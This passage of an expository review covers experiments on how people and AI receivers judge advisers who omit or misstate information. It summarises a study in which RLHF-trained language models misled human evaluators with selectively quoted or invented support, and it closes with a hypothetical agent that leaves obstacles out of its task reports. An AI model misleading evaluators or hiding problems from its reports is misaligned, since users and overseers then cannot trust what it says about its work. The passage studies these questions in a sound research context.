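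All these advisers were wrong half the time by design. A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer also relies on a single adviser, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, but a good chatbot is right far more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always right, and gave each person four difficult questions, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of an invented language. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand.

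After questioning the model, participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the answers it had given the researchers. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them less inclined to follow it. This half did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall. The level of distrust that suits an adviser who is wrong half the time is too high for one who is wrong a quarter of the time, so an experiment that rewards general distrust may prepare people poorly for using a good adviser.

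Looking things up does not reliably solve the problem either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants research the model's answers online, and the participants came away more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Evaluators who can see the whole text may still fail to find what an adviser has left out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a passage of several thousand words, a question about it, and a language model's answer with supporting arguments. Participants had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They accepted 41% to 47% of the original models' wrong answers. After the researchers trained the models to win human approval, which hardly improved the answers, participants accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong ones.

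Some of the support for wrong answers was quoted selectively from the passage and some was invented, so selection alone can't explain the increase. The evaluators were also short of time, which makes them more like shoppers who don't turn the box over than receivers who see a blank screen and misread it.

### Choosing among AI systems with hidden defects

People also have to decide which AI system to use, often from a benchmark score that the seller has chosen to advertise. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built such a market for 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, a participant was given a loan application, a hotel review or a photograph of a skin growth, and could classify it herself or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and defective ones 15%.

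Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label for each system, but not the quality of the data behind it. Every good system had a high label, and so did one in three defective ones. A high label therefore made a system more likely to be good but didn't prove it, while a low label proved that the system was defective. The table compares people's choices with what they could infer from the labels. Its last two rows are calculated from the experiment's design.

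| | 3 of 10 defective | 6 of 10 defective | 9 of 10 defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective systems chosen, no labels | 32.1% | 56.6% | 92.2% |
| Defective systems chosen, with labels | 5.5% | 34.6% | 84.5% |
| Random choice among high labels | 12.5% | 33.3% | 75% |
| Chance that a system with a high label is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues compare people's choices with those of a Bayesian, someone who draws the correct inference from each label. They conclude that people chose defective systems 15 percentage points too often when six of the ten systems were defective and 55 points too often when nine were. These figures seem to come from counting the defective systems with high labels as a share of all ten systems. But someone who sensibly ignores the systems with low labels chooses only among those with high labels. By that standard, people were almost exactly right when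 six systems were defective and about ten points off when nine were. When three were defective, they did better than they should have been able to using the labels alone, for reasons that aren't clear.

The larger mistake was using the systems at all when most were defective. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. When nine systems were defective, even one with a high label was right only 34% of the time, yet people handed over about a third of their decisions whether or not they saw labels. The labels helped people choose between systems, but people didn't consider how many defects a high label might hide.

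People also delegated badly for another reason. In a further group, participants saw the quality of the data too and could identify the one good system with certainty, but they still delegated only 58% of their decisions, so many people evidently prefer their own judgment. The experimenters, rather than a seller, chose what to hide. The study therefore tests how people use incomplete information, like Enke's filtered numbers, and not whether they distrust a sender's motives.

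### AI systems as receivers

AI systems increasingly read what other AI systems write. An insurer may use one to screen claims that a hospital wrote with another. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play sender and receiver in simulated insurance claims, job applications and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver could check, and could state, misstate or omit any of them. The receiver incurred a penalty for checking facts, and the sender incurred one for stating them.

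Unlike the studies of human judges, this one directly measures skepticism about omissions. Mahmud and colleagues call the measure "pessimism". For each omitted fact, they subtract the receiver's estimate of its value from its average value and weight the difference by the fact's importance, then add up the results. A receiver scores 0 if it treats omission as uninformative and above 0 if it marks omitted facts down.

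With 12 facts, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. With 24, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0, so on average they made no allowance for omission. Senders left out much more in the larger game, so skeptical receivers should have scored higher there. But we can't calculate what share of the needed correction the models made, because Mahmud and colleagues don't report how bad the omitted facts were. Some omissions may have been innocent, since stating a fact lowered the sender's payoff and the sender sometimes gained from an accurate estimate.

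Mahmud and colleagues then changed how much of the message the receiver could verify, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver automatically learned the truth of every fact the sender stated, the sender almost stopped making things up and left out unfavorable facts instead. The receiver's estimates improved, but it was less pessimistic about omitted facts than when it could verify nothing. Theory predicts that it would be more pessimistic, because omission is most telling when the sender has no other way to mislead. The receiver seems to have responded to lies with general suspicion, which eased once it could trust the stated facts.

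The adviser experiments had mixed results for AI judges. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges were right 48% of the time with no adviser, 54% with one and 76% with two. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after it heard one adviser. Hearing two opposed advisers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show what the models inferred from missing evidence. Newer models may behave differently.

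### When an AI agent doesn't mention a problem

AI agents now carry out long tasks and then report on their own work, so people increasingly depend on what those reports include. If an agent can't find a file it needs, finishes the task without it and doesn't mention the problem, the user sees a report that looks complete.

None of the experiments above measures how much people discount an AI agent's silence. The adviser experiments measure accuracy and sometimes confidence, and Wen and colleagues measure how often people accept wrong answers. Erlei and colleagues come closer, but no AI system in their market decided what to reveal. Mahmud and colleagues measure reactions to silence directly, but their receivers are language models.

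The results for silent sellers don't easily apply to agents either, because an agent's silence is usually evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 20 of every 100 tasks and mentions it in 12 of them. Of the 88 reports that mention no obstacle, 8 conceal one, so the user should put the chance of a hidden obstacle at 9%. A user who ignores the silence will still put it at 20%, which is too suspicious. The more tempting mistake is to treat a report that mentions no obstacle as proof that there was none.

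An experiment could measure this by giving people a series of such reports and asking, after each clean one, how likely it is that something blocked the work. The agent's records would show the true rate. Researchers could also vary how often the agent mentions obstacles. If it mentioned only 6 of the 20, the right answer would rise from 9% to 15%, although each clean report would look the same.
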